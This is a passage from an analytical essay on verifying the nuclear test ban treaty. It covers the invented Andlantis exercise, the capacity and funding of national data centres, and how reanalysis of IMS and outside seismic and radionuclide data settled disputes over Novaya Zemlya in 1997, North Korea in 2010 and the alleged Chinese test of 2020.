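| Andlantis's seismic recordings | An explosion about 1 km deep | The organisers made them up, around a real earthquake about 10 km deep |
| Infrasound from two mobile arrays | At one array, signals like those after North Korea's 2013 test | The organisers made it up |
| Arrivals at an IMS hydroacoustic station | Independent confirmation of the event | Real signals from the earthquake |
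| Xenon-133 at IMS stations in Germany and Sweden | A release in Bezores | Real samples, probably containing gas from a medical isotope plant at Fleurus, in Belgium |
| Xenon-131m and xenon-133 measured by Andlantis | A delayed leak from an underground test | The organisers made it up |

The first problem was that Andlantis supplied the seismic data at a low sampling rate. Ross and colleagues say this confused participants who tried to mark arrivals, locate the event and measure its magnitude in the usual way. A digital recording can't capture vibrations faster than half its sampling rate, so an analyst needs more than four samples a second to use the band up to 2 cycles a second in which SeisComP normally looks for distant events.

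Slower waves were still usable. An analysis of surface waves with periods of 20 to 50 seconds, from only four stations, pointed to a source that pushes outwards equally in all directions, as an explosion does. The analysis was sound, although the data were false.

Andlantis refused to say where its infrasound arrays were, citing security. A third party then "leaked" satellite images, and participants had to match the outline of an island with a map to find the coordinates. They needed the coordinates before they could load the data into the infrasound tool in NDC-in-a-Box.

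The hydroacoustic signals revealed the deception. The station was about 5,500 kilometres from the event, and sound travels through sea water at roughly 1.5 kilometres a second, so the sound would take about an hour to arrive. Andlantis put the event at 06:20, which would mean an arrival shortly after 07:20. The earthquake actually happened at 08:20 Universal Time, beside the island of Terceira in the Azores, so its sound would have arrived two hours later than that. Andlantis had been using its own time zone without saying so. Once participants corrected the time, they could match the supposed explosion to an event in the REB, and the IMS recordings of that event looked like those of an ordinary earthquake.

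Andlantis's xenon measurements were harder to dismiss. It reported 0.63 millibecquerels per cubic metre of xenon-131m and 2.8 of xenon-133. Xenon-133 decays about twice as fast as xenon-131m, so the proportion of xenon-131m rises as the gas ages, and the figures were consistent with gas trapped underground for weeks after an explosion. The modelled winds were also consistent with a release at the event's location in early March. Participants could reject this evidence only by doubting Andlantis, which had supplied it, and the seismic data gave them good reason to doubt it.

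In this exercise, reanalysing the accuser's data would have led to the wrong answer. The IMS data provided an outside check on a state's claims rather than on Vienna's. The same problem could arise in a real case, because a government that accuses another of testing is likely to offer data from its own sensors.

### What the exercises leave open

In their accounts of the 2013, 2019 and 2024 exercises, the organisers don't report how many centres took part, how many found the right answer or how far their answers agreed. The only difficulty they attribute to participants is the confusion over the sampling rate. The CTBTO's *National Data Centre experts share experiences and expertise* reports that about 100 experts attended the May 2014 workshop in Vienna where the organisers presented the 2013 results. Some of them may not have done the exercise. The exercises are therefore better evidence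 of what the work requires than of how well the centres do it.

The CTBTO certifies the radionuclide laboratories that support the IMS and tests them every year with samples to analyse. It can't easily do the same with national centres, which are voluntary. The closest thing to a grade for national centres is the comparison by Stasic and Laban in September 2024, in which only seven took part.

### How many states can use the data?

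By August 2025, about 2,000 people in 153 states had access to IMS data and IDC products, according to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat of the Preparatory Commission* (2025). That left 34 signatories without access. Some states with access "make limited use of the information", but the document does not give their number. In 2013, around 130 countries had access and 123 had national data centres.

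It is harder to establish how many of the 153 process data themselves, because the CTBTO's figures count users and accounts. The monthly volume that users fetched through SeedLink rose from an average of 600 gigabytes in 2024 to 1.8 terabytes by the end of 2025, but a handful of centres streaming data from more stations could account for most of the increase. The 25 centres that tried out the American analysis program presumably had people who already knew how to review an event. My guess is that a few dozen centres regularly do their own analysis, but the evidence is thin.

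At the 2014 workshop, new centres most often complained of a lack of qualified staff and equipment. One participant said that emerging centres needed "help and guidance from longstanding NDCs". The CTBTO's main response is National Data Centres for All (NDCs4All), a programme it launched in 2022. According to the CTBTO's *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative*, the programme helps states open accounts and name a national centre, trains the staff, and supplies computer systems to the least developed, landlocked developing and small island states. The European Union and Monaco have contributed money.

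According to CTBTO figures, 13 states had created or reactivated accounts under the programme, 17 had established or re-established national centres, and 19 had received equipment by the end of 2025. Somalia and Latvia set up centres that year, and the new systems went to Djibouti, Eswatini, the Gambia, the Solomon Islands and Yemen. An existing institution can serve as the national centre, as the earthquake unit of the University of the West Indies does in Jamaica.

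The words "reactivated" and "re-established" suggest that some centres stop operating, presumably when a trained person leaves or a government loses interest, so we can't add the 17 to the 123 from 2013 to get a current total. The CTBTO is now checking how much the new centres use the data and interviewing their staff, which should show whether the equipment is helping.

Training reaches far more people than equipment does. The CTBTO has trained more than 12,700 technical staff and station operators since 1999. In 2025 it held 24 training events for about 560 people, though eight of the events were for IMS station operators. A typical course in Vienna in 2024 taught participants from 12 countries, including Bolivia, Ethiopia and Myanmar, to find and analyse waveform data with SeisComP. A beginner could leave that course able to open an event and check its arrivals. Reaching the right conclusion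 about Andlantis would also have required some knowledge of infrasound, ocean acoustics, xenon and weather models, and a small centre may have only one or two people to cover all of them.

### The American centre and the Belgian one

The US national data centre is among the best equipped. Sandia National Laboratories' *Geophysical Monitoring System* describes a six-year project, under way in 2018, to rebuild the centre's software. The new system is meant to process and compare signals from hundreds of sources, and Sandia calls its users some of the world's most highly trained analysts. The centre has its own stations and direct feeds like the one from Makanchi, so it can reanalyse Vienna's results and check them against outside data every day.

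The United States also shapes the software that others use. It has given the IDC releases of its new system, and the IDC is building its next generation of waveform software on top of them, with some additions. Other strong centres contribute too. NORSAR, for instance, has supplied a new interface for a program that tracks the smallest event the network could detect at any moment. This sharing is generous, but it means that the IDC and the US centre may soon make some of the same mistakes.

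Belgium's small centre instead concentrates on radionuclides, and works with the Netherlands and Luxembourg on seismic, infrasound and hydroacoustic data. The Belgian National Data Centre's *Summary of activities in 2023* reports that staff reviewed 463 particle spectra in which the IDC had flagged something. They judged most of the detections irrelevant to the treaty and found no clear sign of a nuclear explosion in the rest. They also identified six xenon samples with abnormal amounts or ratios, and concluded that civilian sources were the most likely explanation. Staff looked more closely at a few unusual findings, such as a trace of iodine-131 on the remote island of St Helena.

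The network's 73 particle stations each produce about one sample a day, which adds up to some 26,600 spectra a year, so the Belgian staff reviewed fewer than 2 per cent of them. Starting from the IDC's flags is a sensible use of a small team's time, but it mainly checks for false alarms, because it won't reveal particle detections that the IDC has missed.

Because the Benelux countries share the waveform work, none of them has to employ a specialist in every technology. The three governments could still disagree about an event their experts examined together. The arrangement looks easy to copy where neighbours trust each other, but it would be less useful to a state whose neighbour is under suspicion.

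### Postponed courses and unpaid dues

At the end of November 2026, the CTBTO's *Capacity Building and Training* page listed six events as postponed until further notice, with no reason given. Three concerned analysis: a hydroacoustic course for national centres planned for September, a course for advanced WebGRAPE users in October, and a workshop on atmospheric transport modelling in November. The other three were for people who operate and maintain stations. The December workshop in Montevideo was still going ahead. So was a workshop the following week for Arabic-speaking centres, which was to include an exercise with an invented scenario.

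The CTBTO was short of money by then. By the end of 2025 it had collected only about 84 per cent of that year's dues, compared with about 95 per cent of the dollar portion and 93 per cent of the euro portion a year earlier. The 2025 budget was $81.5 million plus €57.8 million, so roughly $13 million and €9.5 million were unpaid. Member states had also frozen the 2026 budget at the 2025 level, with no adjustment for inflation. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German research institute SWP, reported on 4 August that the US contribution for 2026 was still pending.

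The European Union raised the problem repeatedly in statements published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS. In the *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-ninth session* (2026), from May, it noted that "mitigation measures" were under consideration and asked for contingency proposals in case dues remained unpaid. In the *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-sixth session* (2026), from June, it asked the CTBTO to keep sharing its contingency plans for the "current financial situation".

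None of these documents links the postponements to the missing American money. The EU statements don't mention the United States or any cancelled or delayed courses. Collection had already fallen in 2025, before the 2026 contribution was due, and by May 2026 it had improved slightly. Voluntary contributions also pay for part of the training. In 2025, EU funds enabled people to attend courses and workshops in Austria, Tunisia and Vietnam (CTBTO, 2025). The CTBTO was also preparing a large on-site inspection exercise in Namibia for late 2026, which may have taken up staff and money.

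I think a shortage of money probably played a part, since the CTBTO postponed six events within about three months while looking for savings. It is unknown how much of the shortage was due to Washington. The role of US funding is clearer at the chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the watchdog lacked a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because of missing US payments, and might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria.

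In August, the EEAS's *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-seventh session* (2026) noted that data availability had stayed high in the first half of the year. One would expect this from an organisation that protects its stations first. But if the squeeze lasts, it will affect the weaker centres most, because they depend on Vienna to train their analysts, while Norway and the United States don't.

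### Does equal access make states equal?

Every signatory has the same legal right to the data, and the software, NDC-in-a-Box, is free. In its August statement, the EU called the software "irreplaceable" for independent analysis at national centres. But 34 states have not yet gained anything from access to the data, and an unknown number of others hardly use their accounts. If a dispute breaks out, those states have to rely on somebody else's analysis.

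The usual reply is that not everyone has to check. Vienna can't know in advance which centres will look at an event, and one competent centre is enough to expose a false result. Suppose that Vienna makes a mistake and that each centre examining the event has a 10 per cent chance of noticing it. If n centres look independently, the chance that at least one notices is:

P = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

This is 52 per cent with seven centres and 93 per cent with 25. Even mediocre checking becomes a strong deterrent when enough centres do it, and adding 20 modest centres could help more than slightly improving the best one.

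But the formula assumes that each centre's chance of finding a mistake is independent of the others'. If all 25 use the same program with the same travel times, and the mistake is in the program, they may all miss it. In the extreme case, the chance of discovery stays at 10 per cent however many centres take part. Pooling expertise therefore works best when the experts use different methods, which is an argument for keeping programs like SEISAN in use.

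A few capable centres are probably enough to catch the IDC if it reported a false event. They belong to governments with very different interests, and it is hard to imagine the IDC deceiving American, Russian and Chinese analysts at once. These centres do much less to protect a weak state from a strong one. When two governments with excellent analysts disagree, other states have to decide whom to believe, and they can't do that by counting the experts on each side. Their decision would matter once the treaty is in force, because states with little or no analysis of their own will cast some of the Executive Council's votes on an on-site inspection.

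Such a state could ask several centres with different loyalties and compare their answers, or ask the IDC for expert analysis under the Protocol. It would still need someone of its own who could understand the reply and challenge it, but that takes much less expertise than processing all the IMS data. In the 2024 exercise, an analyst who could look up an earthquake in the REB and open a few IMS recordings had enough to doubt Andlantis's explosion.

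## How were earlier disputes over the data settled?

Less than a year after the treaty opened for signature, US officials told reporters that Russia might have carried out a nuclear test on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997. Seismologists in other countries and at universities used their own data to show that the tremor came from under the sea, more than 100 kilometres from the Russian test site. But independent access to data can also start a dispute. In 2012 the Swedish atmospheric scientist Lars-Erik De Geer used IMS readings to argue that North Korea had secretly set off small nuclear explosions in the spring of 2010.

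### A tremor under the Kara Sea

The 1997 event happened at 02:11 Universal Time on a Saturday. Within about an hour, the prototype data centre in Arlington had automatically placed it in the Kara Sea, east of Novaya Zemlya. Only three primary stations detected the event, and a power surge had knocked out the best station for the region, the ARCES array in northern Norway. Even so, the automatic location was only about 30 kilometres from the best one that NORSAR later calculated.

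*The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* (Ringdal, Kværna and colleagues, 1997) describes an analysis that NORSAR began before Arlington published its reviewed bulletin. NORSAR reanalysed the IMS recordings and collected others from Finland's national network and the Russian array at Apatity. Some seismic wave arrivals were hard to read, so NORSAR and its Russian partners located the event separately, and both placed it at least 100 kilometres from the test site.

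A single station could show almost the same thing. Kevo, in northern Finland, was outside the IMS but had recorded several Soviet tests. P waves, which compress and stretch the rock, travel at about 8 kilometres a second in this region. S waves, which shear it sideways, travel at about 4.5, so the gap between the two arrivals grows with distance. Richards and Kim (1997), in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, compared Kevo's recording with its recording of the last Soviet test, in October 1990. The gap was about eight seconds longer for the new event. If the event was d kilometres further from Kevo than the test site is, then:

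d / 4.5 − d / 8 = 8

This gives d ≈ 82 kilometres, close to the 79 kilometres calculated from the whole network's location, so the event, whatever it was, did not happen at the test site.

The location also made a nuclear test unlikely, because the sea there is about 400 metres deep. Richards and Kim argued that nobody could credibly have tested a weapon there without leaving other signs, such as underwater sound, radioactivity or a large drilling operation.

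| Evidence | Who had it | What it added | Kind of check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMS recordings | Arlington and the national centres | A location at sea | Reanalysis |
| Kevo | Anyone, through an open network run by the US Geological Survey and American universities | The P–S gap and the relative strength of the two waves | Outside data |
| Finnish network and Apatity | NORSAR, through its partners | A firmer location | Outside data |
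| Amderma, a Russian station about 400 km from the event | The Russian partners, on tapes that arrived weeks later | Confirmation of an aftershock and, eventually, the depth | Outside data |
| Satellite images and secret US stations | The US government | Signs of activity at the test site | National technical means |

American academics had less access to the data than many foreign ones. Sykes (1997) reports in *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating* that the US national data centre had published recordings from only three US stations, though anyone could read Arlington's bulletin on the web. The shortage of published recordings is partly why Kevo became so important.

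### What the ratio of P to S waves can show

Location can't settle every case. In September 1997 a magnitude 4 earthquake struck the US test site in Nevada itself. For events like that, seismologists compare the strength of the two kinds of wave:

P/S = amplitude of the P waves / amplitude of the S waves

An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in all directions, which mainly produces P waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces stronger S waves. Explosions therefore tend to have a higher P/S ratio. They still produce some S waves, for instance when P waves hit the surface or a boundary between layers and partly convert to S waves. The rock along the way also weakens the two waves by different amounts, so no single P/S ratio separates explosions from earthquakes everywhere. Analysts have to compare a new event with known explosions and earthquakes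 from the same area, at the same station and in the same frequency band.

At Kevo, the ratio for the August event was clearly lower than for Soviet nuclear tests. Sykes reports that British seismologists found the same at Kevo and at another Finnish station. *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event* (1997), a study from the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, also grouped the event with earthquakes, based on frequencies above 4 cycles a second.

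NORSAR, which had done much to establish the location, was not convinced by this evidence. In *Seismic monitoring of the Barents/Kara sea region* (1998), Ringdal, Kremenetskaya and colleagues showed how much the P/S ratio can vary between seismometers. When the Soviet Union set off a nuclear explosion on the Kola peninsula in 1972, two of NORSAR's seismometers less than 30 kilometres apart recorded ratios that differed by a factor of four. The paper also compared recordings from five seismometers of an earthquake near Novaya Zemlya and a nuclear test of similar size. The earthquake's ratio was slightly lower on average, but higher at one of the five.

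They also objected to comparing events of very different sizes. At NORSAR, larger Novaya Zemlya explosions had higher P/S ratios than smaller ones, at least between 1 and 3 cycles a second. The August event's signals were about a hundred times smaller than those of the October 1990 test, so an explosion that small might also have had a low ratio.

Kim, Fisk and Bottone, in *Analysis of Regional Seismic Data for Underground Explosions*, measured this effect on the same NORSAR recordings. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the ratio against magnitude. The slope was 0.37 per unit of magnitude at 2 cycles a second, 0.23 at 3 and 0.04 at 4. The October 1990 test had a magnitude of 5.6 and the August event about 3.5, a difference of 2.1. At 2 cycles a second, size alone would lower the ratio by a factor of 10^(0.37 × 2.1), or about 6, compared with 3 at 3 cycles a second and only 1.2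 at 4.

So NORSAR's objection is serious at low frequencies but much weaker at high ones. Richards and Kim had used the band from 3 to 8 cycles a second, most of which should be safe from it. The slopes are uncertain because they depend heavily on the two smallest explosions, one of which produced no S waves visible above the noise. Kim and colleagues also found that the ratio did not depend on size in four Chinese tests recorded at Makanchi.

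Analysts can make the test more reliable by measuring motion in all three directions. In *The level of deterrence provided by data from the SPITS seismometer array* (2001), British seismologists examined a chemical explosion on the Kola peninsula and three other small events in the region. On the vertical component, the P waves were stronger than the S waves for all four, so an analyst who looked only at vertical motion could have missed the difference between the explosion and the other events. On the two horizontal components, the S waves were clearly stronger for the three other events but still weaker for the explosion.

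### Why Washington changed its position

On 21 August 1997, Ringdal faxed NORSAR's results to Ralph Alewine, who headed the Pentagon's office for nuclear treaties. The fax described the event as "quite confidently located offshore". A week later, the Washington Times reported that US officials suspected a Russian test of between 100 and 1,000 tons, and quoted Alewine as describing an event with "explosive characteristics". An official US statement quoted by the Arms Control Association used the same phrase but added that the government had reached no conclusion.

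The officials also had satellite images showing helicopters, cables and plugged holes at the test site. Russia said it was doing or preparing experiments that used chemical explosives and nuclear material but caused no chain reaction, which the treaty allows. Sykes thinks someone in the US government saw these preparations, then the tremor, and was too quick to connect them.

Some of the seismic arguments in the press came from misreading the bulletin. A Pentagon official said that the event's depth was zero, which did not fit an earthquake under the sea, but analysts had set the depth to zero only because their data couldn't determine it. Arlington's magnitude of 3.9 was too high. It was an average from only two stations and was not corrected for the unusually strong signals that Scandinavian stations record from this region. NORSAR estimated 3.5 and Sykes 3.25, which would have meant a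 yield of only about 50 tons for an explosion at the test site. A spokesman for the Russian atomic ministry gave a figure that was too low, telling the environmental group Bellona (1997) that it was a natural event of magnitude 1 to 2.

The US Air Force's analysts were the first to change their minds. On 4 September they finished a classified report that put the event at sea, about 130 kilometres from the test site. According to Nilsen (1997), they thought it was most likely a small earthquake, but a senior White House official said the government had not yet decided whether it was a test. Later that month officials were still calling it "unresolved". The Pentagon also withdrew permission for the head of the Arlington centre to present the data at a research conference.

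The Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) reports that the CIA finally announced an outside panel's findings on 4 November. The panel said that the seismic event was "almost certainly" unconnected with the activity at the test site and was not nuclear, but that experts could not be certain whether it was an earthquake or an explosion.

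The location did the most to change minds, because it placed the tremor away from the test site. Open data did not prevent the accusation, though. The Pentagon had already had the Norwegian analysis for a week when the story appeared, and the government took another ten weeks to withdraw the suspicion. Sykes suspects that officials who opposed the treaty leaked the story to make the treaty look unverifiable, but he had supported a test ban for decades and offers no direct evidence of their motives.

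Sykes also claimed that experts in several countries, including Norway, agreed that the event was an earthquake. NORSAR's published view was more cautious. Its analysts had searched the Spitsbergen recordings by eye and found a second event at the same place, a little more than four hours after the first. At magnitude 2.6, it was too weak for Arlington's bulletin. Such an aftershock is typical of earthquakes, but in 1998 Ringdal and his Russian and Norwegian colleagues still wrote that the source of both events "remains unresolved".

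The event's depth provided the best answer. In *Comparison of location procedures* (2002), Schweitzer of NORSAR and Kennett of the Australian National University reread all the available recordings, from 23 stations. Using both the P and S waves recorded at Amderma, they calculated a depth of about 20 kilometres. Without those arrivals, they could not determine the depth. They concluded that the event was at least 10 kilometres deep, far too deep for a bomb. This fits an earlier finding by British seismologists, in *The seismic disturbance on 1986 August 1 near Novaya Zemlya* (1989), that a similar event nearby was an earthquake at a depth of 24 kilometres.

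The panel also warned that Russia had carried out weapons-related experiments at the test site that month, and that the episode showed how hard it is to identify tests with very low yields. That warning still applies, because showing that the tremor was an earthquake did not show what the Russians had been doing on land.

### The barium from North Korea

In May 2010 four stations around North Korea detected an unusual set of radioactive isotopes. De Geer, one of the experts who looked at the data, recalled in Scientific American's *Isotopes Hint at North Korean Nuclear Weapons Tests in 2010* that nobody could explain the isotopes. He spent a year on the problem.

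| Station | Network | What it detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geojin, South Korea | South Korea's own | 13 May: xenon-133 at 2.45 and xenon-135 at 10.01 millibecquerels per cubic metre |
| Takasaki, Japan | IMS | From 15 May: xenon-133, up to 1.49 millibecquerels |
| Okinawa, Japan | IMS | From 15 May: barium-140, up to 0.082 millibecquerels, and lanthanum-140 |
| Ussuriysk, Russia | IMS | From 15 May: lanthanum-140, at roughly a tenth of the Okinawa level |

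De Geer (2012) bases his case in *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010* mainly on the barium. Because barium is a solid, an underground explosion should leave it in the ground. But barium-140 also forms when xenon-140, a gas with a half-life of 13.6 seconds, decays. Only about 5 per cent of that gas is left after one minute, so it must have escaped almost at once for its barium to reach Okinawa. The stations found no iodine-131 or other fission products that a reactor accident would normally release along with the gases. De Geer therefore argues that an explosion forced out gas while the rock held back nearly everything else. Swedish stations had twice seen such barium-rich debris, both times from shallow underground tests.

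De Geer also used the barium to date the fission. Barium decays into lanthanum-140, so the ratio of lanthanum to barium rises from zero towards about 1.15. From the first Okinawa sample, he calculated that the fission had happened at about 06:00 on 11 May, with a range from the start of 10 May to the end of 11 May. He had to correct for gamma rays that strike the detector at the same moment. Without the correction, the range would have started on the afternoon of 13 May.

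The xenon from Geojin also pointed to a recent source. Xenon-135 decays much faster than xenon-133, so the ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 halves about every ten hours. The ratio was about 4 on 13 May, roughly 59 hours after De Geer's estimated time. That is enough time for about six halvings, so the ratio would have started at about 260, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 in a power reactor.

De Geer then traced the air backwards with WebGRAPE. Gerhard Wotawa helped him apply it to Geojin, which is not an IMS station. A source in North Korea fitted the data from all four stations, though the method couldn't pinpoint where in the country it was.

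An explosion on 11 May should have produced detectable xenon-133m at Geojin, but the reported results included none. For a uranium bomb, the expected ratio of xenon-133m to xenon-133 was 2.6 times the highest value the data allowed, and for a plutonium bomb it was 8.4 times. De Geer proposed that old xenon-133 from an earlier test in the same chamber had diluted the sample. A North Korean newspaper had reported on 12 May that scientists had achieved nuclear fusion on 15 April, a national holiday, so he dated the earlier test to about then. The Takasaki station had detected xenon but no barium, so De Geer suggested that this xenon had escaped later, perhaps when workers opened the chamber.

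His full scenario had two tests and three separate releases in May. He estimated the yield of the May explosion at less than 50 tons, or up to about 200 tons if the chamber had muffled it.

### What the critics found

De Geer's explanation of the barium is strong, but the rest of his scenario is less convincing because he had to add a new assumption whenever a measurement did not fit. In 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate* (2015), the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis called the scenario "extraordinarily artificial". Lewis noted that several radiochemists had nevertheless agreed with De Geer's first paper. One of them thought that a single explosion explained the readings best, if one dismissed the xenon at Takasaki. *Low-Yield Nuclear Testing by North Korea in May 2010* (Wright, 2013) reanalysed the evidence with new xenon calculations and a different wind model, HYSPLIT,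 so the case no longer depended on WebGRAPE alone.

De Geer later acknowledged in *Reinforced evidence of a low-yield nuclear test in North Korea* (2013) that the dates from the barium and the xenon had agreed only at the edges of their uncertainties. He still believed that a test had taken place on 11 May.

The most damaging reply used data from outside the IMS. A 50-ton nuclear explosion should shake the ground, and an open station at Mudanjiang in north-eastern China is less than 400 kilometres from North Korea's test site. Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012), in *Seismological Constraints on Proposed Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in Particular Regions*, searched the station's recordings for the five days in De Geer's scenarios, using the signals of known explosions as templates, and found nothing. They concluded that no explosion above about one ton had taken place near the test site on those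 days, unless something had muffled it, and that any explosion they had missed must have had a magnitude below about 2.

De Geer had assumed that a chamber could reduce the signal by a factor of four, but hiding a 50-ton explosion from this search would have required a factor of about fifty. A much smaller explosion is also hard to reconcile with the barium. De Geer estimated that the gas which produced it corresponded to about one ton of explosive yield, give or take a factor of ten. If the whole explosion was only one ton, almost all of its xenon-140 would have had to escape within a minute or so. The scenario could still be possible given the uncertainty in that estimate, or if the test took place elsewhere in North Korea, where the strict limit does not apply, but relying on either makes it harder to believe.

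### The event of 12 May

In 2015 the seismologists Miao Zhang and Lianxing Wen reported what seemed to be the missing tremor, an event of about magnitude 1.4 near the test site shortly after midnight Universal Time on 12 May 2010. They interpreted it as a nuclear test with a yield of about three tons. The event was too small for Schaff and colleagues to have ruled it out.

The event only partly fitted De Geer's case. Its yield was far below his figure of 50 tons, and it occurred just after the end of his time range. 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate Continues* (2015) pointed out that North Korea's fusion announcement had appeared in the media more than seven hours before the event. De Geer had suggested that the announcement reported the test's success, but this was impossible if the event was the test. Satellite images of the site were inconclusive.

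Other seismologists then examined the event with the P/S ratio, and later studies judged it an earthquake. Kim, Richards and Schaff, who had already rejected De Geer's scenario, reached this conclusion with Koch in 2017. North Korea is a good place to use the ratio because the country has tested repeatedly in almost the same spot. *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (Kitov and Rozhkov, 2017) compared all six announced tests with six small aftershocks and found a very clear separation at high frequencies. At one South Korean array, the chance that any of the aftershocks belonged with the explosions was below 0.004 per cent. Kitov and Rozhkov warned that this result could not simply be extended to ordinary earthquakes in the area. An event of magnitude 1.4 also has a much weaker signal than most of the events they compared.

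The seismic evidence persuaded most of the critics, but De Geer defended his conclusion again in 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate* (2015). Lewis thought a test in May 2010 was a reasonable hypothesis and found some of the evidence intriguing, but wrote "I don't buy it" in The National Interest's *Did North Korea Conduct a Secret Nuclear Test in 2010?* If the event of 12 May was an earthquake, no known tremor matches the radioactivity, and the barium still lacks a generally accepted explanation.

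A closer analysis of the Geojin sample might help, since the whole argument about an earlier test depends on the missing xenon-133m. De Geer could reanalyse the spectra from the three IMS stations, but for Geojin he had only two concentrations that a South Korean politician had made public, so he had to estimate the uncertainties, detection limits and hours of sampling from his experience with similar equipment. The Geojin station belongs to South Korea's national network, so the treaty gives other states no right to its data.

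## What did reanalysis show about the alleged Chinese test of June 2020?

Every signatory had a right to the main recording in the 2026 dispute because it came from Makanchi, an IMS station. The signal was weak, and there are now four interpretations of it. The United States says it shows one nuclear explosion, and the CTBTO says it shows two events of unknown cause. NORSAR found waves that looked like an explosion's but could also have come from an earthquake. SWP, the German research institute, suggests an explosion followed by the collapse of an underground cavity.

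### From accusation to evidence

Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament on 6 February 2026 that "China conducted one such yield-producing nuclear test on June 22 of 2020" (Michigan Public, 2026). He also said that China was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and had hidden its testing by decoupling, which means exploding the device in a large underground cavity so that it shakes the surrounding rock less. The United States had voiced suspicions about Lop Nur since 2019, but *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) calls this the first direct US accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory.

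The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, replied the same day that the IMS had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and that more detailed analyses had not changed this finding (*Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, 2026). Five days later, China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited that statement against the US accusation, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry (2026).

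On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the first technical details at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington. He said that Makanchi had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at 09:18 Universal Time, and that there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but "a singular explosion". Brumfiel (2026), in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, reports that Yeaw would not say how big the explosion was, or whether the United States had intelligence beyond the seismic readings. The same day, the CTBTO (2026) said in a second statement that the IMS had detected two very small events at 09:18, 12 seconds apart, and that "with this data alone" nobody could assess their cause with confidence.

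NORSAR published its analysis on 19 February and said it could neither confirm nor refute a nuclear test. Four days later Yeaw took a seismic trace to Geneva, where he spoke more cautiously of a "probable explosion", based on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes (Tribune Chronicle, *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). China's ambassador there called the accusation a pretext for the United States to resume testing. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, point out that China denied the test without commenting on the two seismic events.

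### Do the CTBTO's two statements conflict?

Osugi found it unclear why the CTBTO first reported nothing suspicious and then, 11 days later, gave locations for two events. He suspected that the US government and the CTBTO had been in contact in the meantime. Part of the explanation may be that the first accusation seems to have named only a day, not a time. The two events were too small for the REB, whose only entry for the region on 22 June was a larger event at 10:38. Once somebody had named 09:18, an analyst could check the recording at that minute for signals that the routine procedures had missed.

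The two statements are compatible if "consistent with" has a narrow meaning. On 6 February Floyd said that the IMS could *detect* test explosions of about 500 tons or more. On 17 February he said that it could *identify* events consistent with such explosions. Floyd (2026) told the Conference on Disarmament on 23 February, in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, that the network often detects much smaller events. However, it cannot always determine what caused them. So the CTBTO apparently calls an event "consistent with" a test only if the data show positive signs of one. The two events were too weak to show such signs, so they did not meet that standard.

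Most people would understand the phrase differently. If nobody can tell what caused an event, it is consistent with both a test and an earthquake. The first statement was wrong in that ordinary sense, or at least claimed more than the data could support. The reference to "more detailed analyses" made matters worse, because it suggested that analysts in Vienna had looked closely and found nothing to worry about.

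Rodgers and Bermudez, two analysts at a Washington research institute, read the first statement the same way as Li Song. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* quotes it to support their finding that there was no sign of a test. The CTBTO could have avoided this reading by saying on 6 February that it could not assess events below 500 tons. That would also have been more consistent with the Protocol, which leaves judgements about the nature of an event to states.

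### How well can one station place an event?

In 1997, the strongest evidence clearing Russia was the tremor's location, which was clearly under the sea. The CTBTO's coordinates for June 2020, 40.65° N, 89.22° E and 41.08° N, 89.63° E, might seem to clear China in the same way. Osugi puts both more than 100 kilometres from the Lop Nur test site. They are also about 59 kilometres apart, which seems to rule out an explosion and a collapse in the same cavity.

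But these coordinates are much less precise than they look. NORSAR found the signal only at the Makanchi array, and with one array an analyst has to estimate the location from just the direction the waves came from and the distance implied by the time between the P and S arrivals.

Makanchi is at about 46.8° N, 82.3° E. The CTBTO's two points are nearly the same distance from it, about 865 and 880 kilometres, and differ mainly in direction, by a little less than four degrees. A wave takes about half a second to cross the array, and a four-degree change in its direction changes the arrival times at opposite edges by only about 0.03 seconds, little more than one sample at 40 samples a second. Analysts can measure a strong signal more precisely than that, but noise can easily cause an error of this size in a weak one. The two events may therefore have happened in the same place.

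The distance is uncertain too. With the wave speeds used for the 1997 event, 8 and 4.5 kilometres a second, each second of error in the P–S gap moves the event by about 10 kilometres:

1 / (1/4.5 − 1/8) ≈ 10.3 kilometres per second

Yeaw put the test site about 720 kilometres from Makanchi, so the CTBTO's points are roughly 150 kilometres too far from Makanchi for an event at the test site. An error that large would mean misreading the gap between the P and S waves by about 15 seconds, which would be surprising for a clear signal. But the S waves were weak, and there were two events 12 seconds apart. If an analyst paired the P wave of the first with the S wave of the second, the gap would be 12 seconds too long and the calculated location would move 120 kilometres further from Makanchi. The CTBTO's statement gives neither arrival times nor error ellipses, so it can't be used to check whether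 anything like this happened.

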